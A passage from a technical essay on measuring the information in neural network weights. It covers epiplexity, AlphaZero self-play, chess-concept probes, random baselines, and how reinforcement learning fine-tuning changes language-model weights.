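Training erased 200,000 bits of noise and added 30,000 bits of pattern. The network therefore became 170,000 bits simpler if noise counts towards complexity, but 30,000 bits more complex if noise is excluded. During overfitting there is no more noise to erase, so both measures rise by 90,000 bits. This could explain why the QuBD score fell and then rose. In grokking, a simple rule may replace memorised answers, which would lower both measures. A code that replays the training run would not show this drop, because each update can only add bits.

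Real training changes most weights slightly instead of replacing some of them. Small changes can add information without erasing much noise, in which case a score such as QuBD barely changes. This may be why the top plane of the Pythia models stayed nearly flat for so long, while the local volume of a smaller Pythia model shrank quickly early in training.

When the initialisation serves as a prior, the number of bits needed to specify a network's behaviour depends on how many weights affect that behaviour. If 10,000 of the signs affect it before training and 200,000 do afterwards, specifying the behaviour takes 10,000 bits for the untrained network and 200,000 for the trained one. The number rises even though the learned pattern is regular, because the prior assigns the same probability to regular and irregular patterns.

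The spectral measures use the same baseline as QuBD, since the Marchenko–Pastur law describes a matrix of pure noise. But α is not measured in bits. A fall in α can mean that a layer has less noise or more learned structure, and whether to call that simpler or more complex is a matter of wording. Epiplexity avoids this ambiguity by measuring structure separately from noise.

When the initial weights are generated from a seed, as they were in the random baselines for the 100 pretrained models, a short program can reproduce them, so they add very little to the network's Kolmogorov complexity. If the network in the example above were seeded, its Kolmogorov complexity would rise by about 30,000 bits during training, while an estimate that does not account for the seed would fall by 170,000.

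## Self-play networks before and after training

A trained image classifier or language model gets its information from labels or text that the sender has to supply. AlphaZero generates all of its own training games, so a short program and a few random seeds are enough to reproduce its trained weights, even though those weights encode very strong chess play.

### A short program and a large file

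*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the settings of a full chess run. The network takes a position as input and returns a probability for each move and an expected result. With its random initial weights, it plays at least 30,000 games to fill a buffer with a million positions. Before every move, a tree search runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves, guided by the network's probabilities and by earlier simulations, until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. The share of simulations that try each move gives the search policy π, which is usually a better guide than the network's probabilities p.

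Gradient descent then moves p towards π, and the predicted result towards the actual one, over a million steps of 4,096 positions each. The self-play games switch to the latest weights every 1,000 steps. New games replace the oldest ones in the buffer.

The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, as Finzi and colleagues point out, and the training algorithm is also short. If the whole program takes 20,000 bytes, then about 160,000 bits, including the seeds for the initial weights, the exploration noise and the choice of moves, determine the trained network exactly. (Real runs use many machines, so an exact rerun would also have to fix the order in which games reach the buffer.) The main body of the network has about 23 million weights, which take up about 90 megabytes, roughly 4,500 times as much as the program. The trained network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny compared with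 the size of its file, and hardly larger than the untrained network's.

Shannon's information theory leads to the same conclusion, since a deterministic process f cannot increase entropy:

H(f(X)) ≤ H(X), and likewise K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + a constant.

Finzi and colleagues think both standards clearly fail to capture what AlphaZero learned, because they count it as almost nothing even though the weights contain openings, tactics and piece values that nobody programmed in.

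Perfect play also has a short program, which sharpens the puzzle. The minimax algorithm follows every line of play to the end and assumes that each side always chooses its best move. It takes time exponential in the size of the board, but its description is far shorter than AlphaZero's weights. A perfect player therefore has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the weights of AlphaZero, which plays less well.

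Self-play may not find such a short rule, even when there is one that is also fast to compute. In the game of Nim, players take objects from piles, and the winning strategy is to leave piles whose sizes, written in binary, have an even number of ones in every column. This is a parity rule, the kind of function that random networks almost never compute. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Zhou and Riis's argument that AlphaZero-style agents can become champions at games of this type without becoming true experts, because self-play gives them little evidence of the underlying structure.

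### Structure and randomness under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to an assumption in both theories, that the observer has unlimited computing power. They replace it with a limit of T steps. Let X be the data, and consider every program P that can calculate the probability of any outcome, and draw samples, within the limit. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ],

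where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average length of the data when P supplies the code. The two parts of the minimum have separate names:

- The epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program. It measures structure that the observer can use.
- The time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ], the bits that remain unpredictable to that observer.

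An invented example shows how the time limit affects both. Suppose that only three programs are worth considering for a million bits of data:

| Program | Running time | Program length | Data length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of common symbols | One second | 1,000 bits | 900,000 bits | 901,000 bits |
| A large set of learned patterns | One minute | 50,000 bits | 600,000 bits | 650,000 bits |
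| Exact simulation of the source | A thousand years | 2,000 bits | 100,000 bits | 102,000 bits |

With a time limit of one second, the epiplexity is 1,000 bits. It rises to 50,000 bits with a limit of one hour and falls to 2,000 with unlimited time. A trained chess network is like the program for the one-hour limit, and minimax is like the program for unlimited time. The network has to be large because it substitutes for a full minimax search, which would take too long for anyone to run.

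Random data have almost no epiplexity under any limit, because a very short program can assign the same probability to every string. This is also true of data that only look random. Let G be a cryptographically secure generator that stretches a random seed of k bits to n bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for any observer limited to polynomial running time,

n − 2 − n·ε(k) < H(G) ≤ n + c and S(G) ≤ c + n·ε(k),

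where c is a constant and ε(k) is the advantage that a fast test can have in telling the output from true randomness. This advantage shrinks faster than any power of 1/k.

Seeded initial weights fit this description if the random number generator is secure, but some libraries use generators that aren't. A few extra lines of code convert the generator's output to the bell-shaped distribution that initialisation requires. With a secure generator, an untrained network has very high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity. Treating the initialisation as noise includes that entropy in the measurement, whereas treating it as given counts only structure, and there is none before training.

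The theorem applies to an observer who doesn't know the seed. For one fixed list of weights, the best program could contain the seed, and the entropy would fall to zero. Epiplexity is a property of data rather than of a network. The network is the program P, and the codes that replay a training run estimate P's length.

The time limit must also be shorter than AlphaZero's own training run, which took thousands of hours on specialised chips. An observer with that much computing time could run the short program, obtain the trained network and use it, so the short program would count as P. The weights contain a lot of information only for an observer with less computing time.

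### Simple rules that produce structure

Theory alone does not show that a short program can produce megabytes of structure. Finzi and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow without limit, but they could guarantee only logarithmic growth in the size of the data, which they describe as very modest. For evidence of larger amounts, they relied on experiments with elementary cellular automata.

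An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens.

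| Rule | What each cell does | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Low | Low |
| 30 | Becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 or if it or its right neighbour is 1, but not if both hold | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Changes state if at least one neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out, so the row just moves 48 places to the right, and the models learned this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and the models kept improving as they trained for longer. All three programs have the same length and running time, so neither length nor running time predicts how much structure a program will create.

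A second experiment with rule 54 resembles the contrast between a trained chess network and minimax. Some models had to predict the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. With little compute, the direct models gave the shorter description, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Beyond a certain amount of compute, models that wrote out every fourth row suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped. These models had probably learned the simple rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. In chess, minimax would need far more compute than is feasible to do better than the trained network.

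This makes the explanation of AlphaZero plausible, but it is not a measurement. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses AlphaZero only as an argument, and no one appears to have published an estimate of this kind for its weights. The closest evidence in the paper comes from human games on the website Lichess. Finzi and colleagues trained models of up to 160 million weights on 5 billion tokens of these games, in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the players had reached it.

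The second format had higher entropy and epiplexity, except at small computing budgets. After further training on 50,000 examples, models that had learned from it solved chess puzzles about as well as models that had learned from the first format, but were clearly better at judging which side had the stronger position. A network can therefore learn different amounts from the same games, depending on what it has to predict. Chess games as a whole fell between small pictures and web text.

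### A code for self-play

The length of a description of AlphaZero depends on how much of the training run the receiver has enough compute to repeat. Most of the run's computation goes into the 800 simulations for each move. The code in this subsection is a constructed example, not one from the literature. It transmits bits so that the receiver doesn't have to run those simulations.

The sender and receiver share the program, the seeds and therefore the untrained network. Only the sender runs the search. At each position, the sender draws a move from the search policy π and transmits it using the network's probabilities p, which the receiver can also calculate. Each move takes about KL(π‖p) bits to send with requential coding's method for transmitting samples. The receiver plays the move and works out the result of the game from the rules. Both then train on the same games and get the same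 new network.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search changes these to 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05. The divergence is 0.75·log₂(1.5) + 0.2·log₂(0.667) + 0.05·log₂(0.25), or about 0.22 bits. Naming the chosen move with an ordinary code based on the network's original probabilities would take 1.21 bits on average. The other 0.99 bits only record the random choice among several acceptable moves.

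At 0.2 bits per move, a million moves take 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. These bits let the receiver skip nearly all of the search, since one evaluation by the network replaces about 800.

| What the receiver can afford | What the sender transmits | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Search, self-play and training | Program and seeds | 20 kB |
| Self-play and training without search | Program, seeds and the search's choices | 20 kB, plus 25 kB per million moves |
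| Only running the finished network | The weights | 90 MB, less any compression |

Like the list of seeds from a genetic algorithm, this code records choices among candidates that the receiver can generate. The information in it comes from calculation, because the search uses only the rules of chess and the network's own estimates to improve on p. If p matched π everywhere, the moves would add nothing to the code's length, and the network would have nothing more to learn from a search of that size.

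Self-play suits this kind of code because the search starts from the network's current probabilities, so the targets it produces are never far from what the network already predicts. *Learning to Play* describes the result as a natural curriculum, in which examples go from easy to hard. The first games should take especially few bits to encode, because an untrained network's evaluations mean little and the search adds little except where a simulation reaches the end of a game.

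Encoding a full run would take much more than 25 kilobytes. The run that McGrath and colleagues describe had a million steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 4.1 billion positions including repeats. At 0.2 bits per move, the code would become as long as the plain file of weights after about 3.6 billion moves. Whether the code is shorter than the file in practice depends on the number of different moves and on the true average divergence, which is only assumed to be 0.2 bits. Anyone with the search records of a run could calculate the code's length.

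The code also describes a slightly different network from AlphaZero's, because the receiver trains on one move drawn from π rather than on the whole distribution. For a given set of positions, the receiver's gradient is the same on average but noisier. The receiver would also need a few bits per game for early resignations. As with requential coding, in practice one would calculate the code length without sending anything.

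### Epiplexity over rounds of self-play

Language models can also train on tasks that they set themselves. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked whether this kind of training keeps producing data worth learning from. They ran an existing method, Absolute Zero, on Qwen2.5 3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights. The model acted both as a proposer, which writes programming tasks, and as a solver, which attempts them. In induction tasks, the solver writes a program that fits given inputs and outputs. In abduction tasks, it finds an input that would make a given program produce a given output, and in deduction tasks, it works out a program's output from a given input.

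After each of nine rounds, they used the corrected form of prequential coding to estimate the epiplexity of the new tasks from the loss curve of a model trained on them. The table gives the results for two kinds of task, with epiplexity in thousands of bits.

| Round | Induction: solver reward | Induction: epiplexity | Abduction: solver reward | Abduction: epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.296 | 75.7 | 0.147 | 48.8 |
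| 2 | −0.282 | 76.7 | 0.569 | 49.4 |
| 3 | −0.273 | 458.9 | 0.733 | 49.2 |
| 4 | −0.227 | 459.6 | 0.775 | 162.5 |
| 5 | −0.157 | 76.5 | 0.847 | 50.2 |
| 6 | −0.197 | 76.7 | 0.900 | 177.6 |
| 7 | −0.188 | 462.1 | 0.878 | 181.3 |
| 8 | −0.188 | 77.2 | 0.908 | 183.3 |
| 9 | −0.150 | 474.3 | 0.941 | 49.2 |

The solver's reward mostly rose, while the epiplexity fluctuated. Liu and colleagues concluded that the reward can rise even when the self-play loop has stopped generating new structure, and that lasting progress requires a growing supply of new structure.

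These figures describe the generated tasks, not the weights of the model that played, so they cannot show whether those weights became more complex. The observer was also pretrained, so the starting point was not a random initialisation.

The jumps may not fully reflect changes in the tasks. For induction, every value is close to either 76,000 or 460,000 bits, and the deduction tasks also fall into two groups. Data that changed gradually would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The estimator may be part of the cause. It trains for several passes over a small dataset and reports the value from whichever pass gives the shortest total description. If the best pass changes from one round to the next, the estimate can jump even though the tasks are much the same. The method also subtracts the final loss on the training examples themselves, so it can count some memorised detail as structure.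 Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few people have tested epiplexity as a metric, and that it cannot replace accuracy on the tasks.

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) used the same idea to generate training data, rewarding a generator for producing text with high estimated epiplexity. A language model trained on this text did better on a standard set of language tests than one trained on text from a fixed generator.

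Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went back to starting both networks from random weights and removed even the rules of a game. One network, the generator, writes short programs for a simple universal computer, and the other, the learner, trains to predict their output one byte at a time. The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by inserting random bytes, which have high entropy but contain nothing to learn. They chose instead to give a program a high reward if training on its output would move the learner's weights further in the direction they have moved since the halfway point of the run so far.

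The learner's predictions of real text, images, speech and music improved steadily with computing power, although neither network had trained on real data. Improvement was much slower when the programs came from a fixed random source. The team used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so those settings carried a little outside information. Cowsik and colleagues did not measure the description length of the weights. But a short program and its seeds produced the weights, so the learner is another network with low Kolmogorov complexity that has acquired useful structure through computation.

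### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's layers

McGrath and colleagues studied what AlphaZero learned, which a count of bits doesn't show, by looking for human chess concepts in the network from random initialisation to the end of training. They used probes, small models trained to predict a concept from a network's internal values. Each probe was a weighted sum of the 16,384 values in one layer, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. If a model this simple can predict a concept, the layer encodes that concept in an accessible form.

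Some concepts, such as king safety, threats and mobility, were parts of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The researchers wrote another 116, for features such as forks, pins and open files. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. Because the positions and the probing method stayed the same, any change in accuracy between checkpoints had to come from the network.

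They also ran two controls. One trained the probes directly on the network's input, to find out what the network's processing had added. The other trained the probes to predict random numbers, to check that they could not fit just anything. The randomly initialised network at step 0 served as a further baseline. It already spreads the 7,616 input numbers over more than twice as many internal values, which can make a concept easier to read off without any learning.

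Stockfish's overall score was very hard to predict early in training. The probes began to improve after about 16,000 steps, and from step 64,000 the probes on the tenth and later layers explained more than 75% of the variation in the score. Many other concepts began to emerge around step 32,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

The probes could predict the number of each player's pieces from every layer at every checkpoint, including the untrained one, because the input encodes where the pieces are. They could predict the difference in material between the two sides only after training. Without the untrained baseline, a study might have attributed both results to learning.

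Some concepts were easiest to predict from an early layer and harder to predict from later ones. The network may have used them for later calculations and then discarded them, or stored them in a form that a weighted sum could not recover. Several concepts about pawns were hard to predict at any stage.

Everything a layer contains already follows from the position on the board, so the layer adds no information in Shannon's sense. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the layers make the information in the position available to an observer with limited computing power, here the probe. Epiplexity depends on the same idea.

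The moves changed over much the same period. White has 20 legal first moves, and the untrained network rates them about equally, so the entropy is about log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. After a million steps, three runs with different seeds had entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits. The KL divergence from a uniform policy equals the drop in entropy, so training moved the network's first-move policy about 1.3 to 1.6 bits away from uniform. Most of the shift to standard openings happened between steps 25,000 and 60,000. The network had used up the first million positions within 250 steps, so the shift was not a delayed effect of the random games running out.

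In recorded human play, by contrast, the entropy of first moves increased over time. It was only 0.33 bits in games from before 1800, because nearly everyone moved the king's pawn, and 1.87 bits in top-level games at the end of the twentieth century.

The seed still affected the trained network's play. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, four runs differed over Black's third move. Two gave about 90% probability to the Berlin defence, and the other two gave 86% and 89% to the older reply, a pawn move. Opening theory rates the two moves about equally. The choice is therefore one bit of information that came from chance rather than from the rules, although the chance could have been in the exploration noise as well as the initial weights.

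### Untrained networks as a control

Without a comparison to random weights, a method can seem to find learned concepts where there are none. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's values from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model then describes each feature, and a test scores how well that description predicts where the feature is active.

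They applied the tool to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with their checkpoints at step 0, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size. In many settings, particularly for the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Only a control in which each word received fresh random values each time it appeared scored near chance.

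The likely reason is that text has structure that survives random processing. If a word appears rarely and always enters the network as the same list of numbers, a feature at any depth can respond to it, and "active on this word" is an accurate description of that feature. Features in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

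The random copies whose weights matched the trained model's in size resembled that model more closely than the true initialisation did. Comparing the trained model with its initialisation therefore mixes the effect of learning with the effect of a change in weight size. The shuffle tests on weight matrices showed a similar problem.

Trained networks seem easier to distinguish from untrained ones in board games than in language. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. They suggest that words are already rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork depends on several pieces at once and need not be rare, so nothing in an untrained network would single it out.

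More recent studies mostly examine Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The version in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a word. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes earlier work by Jenner and colleagues, who found that Leela's network looks ahead to later moves without the tree search. McGrath and colleagues had found a hint of this in AlphaZero, where probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate.

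A concept can be present in a layer without deciding the move. McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show only correlation, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences in Leela's network can override its look-ahead. The same paper cites a study of the superhuman Go program Leela Zero, but that study measured how far the predictions at different layers diverged and did not identify concepts.

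## Reinforcement learning from a pretrained start

AlphaZero starts reinforcement learning from random weights. This would hardly work for a language model, because random strings of words almost never solve a problem and so almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore pretrain the model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, then tune it with reinforcement learning. One can compare the tuned model with either the random weights from before pretraining or the pretrained checkpoint.

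In most of the experiments below, the reward comes from a program that checks answers to mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a policy gradient algorithm makes the rewarded ones more probable. The most common such algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same problem. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce solutions from another source.

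### Two references, two complexities

K(tuned | pretrained) is the length of the shortest program that turns the pretrained weights into the tuned ones, and K(tuned | random) starts from the initial weights instead. By the chain rule,

K(tuned | random) ≤ K(pretrained | random) + K(tuned | pretrained) + a logarithmic term.

The first term on the right is large because pretraining puts a lot of information into the weights. If requential coding's figure of about 1 bit per weight holds for a model with 7 billion weights, the term could be as large as 7 billion bits. The second term can be as small as the length of the short program that makes the change. A receiver can usually undo a short list of changes as easily as make it, so the tuned network can't be much simpler than the pretrained one. All this assumes the receiver lacks the pretraining text and so can't rerun pretraining from the seed.

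Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured a related quantity from both starting points. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given the weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ.

The program doesn't have to output particular weights. It may contain a compressed prompt, compressed examples to tune the model on, or a small set of extra weights. With Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the highest score reached on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was 1.1% starting from random weights and 67.6% starting from pretrained ones. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits. Starting from weights the developers had already tuned, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further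 improvement, although this may partly be because the developers' tuning data included the GSM8K training problems.

The 1.1% shows that the task's own training examples were nowhere near enough to replace pretraining. It is not a limit on what a program could do from random weights, since a long enough program could contain the pretrained ones.

### Low-rank adaptation

The usual way to keep the change small is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

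W′ = W + (α/r)·BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant. The rank, r, is the largest number of independent directions in which the change can act. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Training adjusts only A and B, which have r(d + k) entries between them. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192 and a rank-16 adapter has 131,072. Random-subspace training also restricts the change beforehand, but LoRA lets gradient descent choose the directions.

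Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA with tuning every weight of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. The researchers avoided Qwen models because pretraining data had already improved those models' mathematics. With reinforcement learning, rank-1 adapters, about 3 million parameters in total, matched the peak accuracy of full tuning. With supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset became too large for them. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that another group found that LoRA matched or slightly beat full tuning when training LLaMA-7B on human preferences.

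### One bit per attempt

Thinking Machines Lab had expected this result because a reward contains so little information. In a policy gradient, the update from one attempt is

update = advantage × ∇ log p(answer),

where the advantage is the reward minus the average reward. The gradient on the right depends on the model and on the answer it wrote, but not on the reward. Whatever the update reveals about which answers earn rewards must therefore come through the advantage. If the advantage can take M values, that is at most log₂ M bits, or one bit when an answer is simply right or wrong. It is less if the result is predictable. A model that already solves nine problems in ten gets about 0.47 bits per attempt, and one that never succeeds gets none. Supervised fine-tuning supplies roughly one bit per token, and a solution can have thousands of tokens.

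The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of entries in the rank-1 adapter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, made 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards contained at most 5.3 million bits. Pretraining is much larger in scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the weights of GPT-4 at about 30 trillion bits.

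One can turn this count into a code like those that replay a training run. As a constructed example, suppose the sender and receiver share the pretrained model, the problems, the training program and the seed. The receiver generates the same answers as the sender, who transmits only whether each one was right, and both then make the same update. If the rerun matches to the last digit, 320,000 bits are enough to reproduce every tuned weight, no matter how many weights have changed. A receiver who also has the program that checks the answers doesn't need those bits, just as the rules of chess are enough to score AlphaZero's games.

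The limit applies to policy gradients with a single reward at the end of each attempt. A method that also trains the model to predict its environment's responses could learn much more from each attempt.

### Thirteen trained numbers

If the rewards contain so little, even a rank-1 adapter may be far larger than necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this with a method called TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix, they found the two directions that it stretches most, and allowed only changes of the form

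W′ = W + U·S·(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)·Vᵀ.

U, S and V describe the two directions and how far W stretches them, and the P's are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many or all of the weight matrices can share. As in random-subspace training, the file needs only the trained numbers, because a receiver with the pretrained model can regenerate everything else. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The researchers also picked the best of seven learning rates, which adds less than 3 bits. The program and seeds would take far more space than the trained numbers.

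The table gives their results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on 8,523 hard problems. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and the average also includes two other tests.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
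| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

On average, tuning 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full tuning, and tuning 196 gave 87%. The best-known result comes from separate runs on GSM8K's own training problems, where tuning 13 numbers raised the model's score to 91%. Morris and colleagues describe this as a 15-point gain over a baseline of 76%. But the table gives 88.2% for the same untuned model, and 76.0% is their baseline for the smaller 3-billion-weight model. If 88.2% is the right comparison, the gain on GSM8K is only about three points, and the harder tests are better evidence that the method works.

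With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached only 83% with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and that supervised fine-tuning doesn't indicate which ones do. Rewards separate the useful details from the rest, because only the useful ones correlate with success over many attempts.

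Sparse rewards can't fully explain why a small change is enough. Zhu and colleagues trained students with the same kind of adapter for their generalisation bounds, but a teacher gave feedback on every token of the students' own answers. On mathematics, this dense feedback led to rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning did after the same number of steps. A small change may therefore be enough because the model learns from its own answers, however much feedback it gets on each one.

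*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the TinyLoRA experiments on ten models from four families, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. It confirmed that tuning a handful of numbers retains much of the gain from full tuning in Qwen2.5 models. It also tuned the numbers without gradients, by trying values, counting how many problems the model then solved, and using a statistical model of the results to pick the next values. For models with 7 to 8 billion weights, this method needed about 2,000 answers on average to exceed the final accuracy that GRPO had reached with 101,000. Accuracy was measured with the model always choosing the most probable token, a measure GRPO can't optimise directly. At one bit per answer, about 2,000 bits were enough to find good values.

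### Which weights change

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged, even though it can adjust all of them. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after tuning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, which they defined to include methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The share was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6–15% of weights were unchanged.

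They then repeated two of the training runs, but allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. Accuracy was as good as before or slightly better, and every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the original run.

A sparse change can still require a long description. If a fifth of 7 billion weights change, recording which ones takes about 0.72 bits per weight, or 5 billion bits in total, not counting the new values. The list of rewards for the MATH run is about 16,000 times shorter.

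Much of the sparsity also comes from the storage format of the weights. Most models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Changes to a weight w smaller than roughly |w|/256 disappear in rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, the optimiser Adam moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the stored value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

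In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights in models from three families received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. The training program kept a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights in which the small changes added up, so rounding delayed the changes but did not lose them. Sending other computers only the changed values reduced a 14 GB transfer to 140 MB. The smaller file is still about 1.1 billion bits long, while the rewards used in the step contain at most one bit per answer.

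Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their own training with 32-bit weights. The models performed identically, but the sparsity was gone.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which is a large difference for a very small weight. With a much stricter tolerance, the unchanged share fell from 96% to 72% for one model and from 81% to 52% for another. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tolerance proportional to each weight and still found a difference between the methods, with 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

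Rounding can't explain everything, because the visible changes fall in similar places from run to run. *The Path Not Taken* compared five models that different teams had tuned from the same checkpoint with different data and algorithms. For a typical matrix, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37–47% expected by chance. This overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated the pretrained matrices without changing the model's function. The pretrained weights therefore influence where the larger changes occur, and rounding hides the smaller ones elsewhere. A higher learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

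Training on text that already has high probability under the model seems to be the main cause of the small changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

### The rank of the change

Full tuning produces changes of full or nearly full rank, even though rank-1 adapters work well. In four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average rank of the change was more than 99% of the maximum, and Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes with every algorithm they tried.

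Rank counts every direction equally, however weak. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of changes has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in each of the other 999. Its rank is 1,000, although the first direction accounts for about 91% of its squared size. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) tested the strongest direction alone, scaled up to keep the total size of the change the same. A follow-up, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), describes the resulting models as virtually equal in reasoning to fully tuned ones. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) also found, in models that reason about images, that the changes in the middle and later layers were concentrated in a few directions.

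Papers disagree to some extent about which directions matter. *The Path Not Taken* reports that full reinforcement learning mostly avoids the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices, and that training only the weights most involved in those directions gave poor results. Yet TinyLoRA confines all its changes to the two strongest directions and still works. Both can be true if many different changes produce the same improvement. In that case, the sparsity and rank of the change from one training run are poor guides to the smallest change that would have been enough.

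### How far the outputs move

KL divergence measures the change in what the model writes, whatever has happened to the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot controller on picking up a can. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning lost much less of the model's performance on unrelated tests than supervised fine-tuning did. The best predictor of the loss was

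E[ KL(π₀‖π) ],

where π₀ is the model before tuning, π is the tuned model, and the average is over prompts from the new task. In a small image network, this explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models it explained 71%.

They explain the advantage of reinforcement learning by its tendency to find a solution close to the starting model. They proved this under idealised conditions, and a simple case shows the size of the change. Let s be the probability that the untuned model answers a problem correctly. Now remove all the wrong answers and keep the relative probabilities of the right ones, which multiplies each of them by 1/s. The resulting policy, q, has

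KL(q‖π₀) = log₂(1/s) bits,

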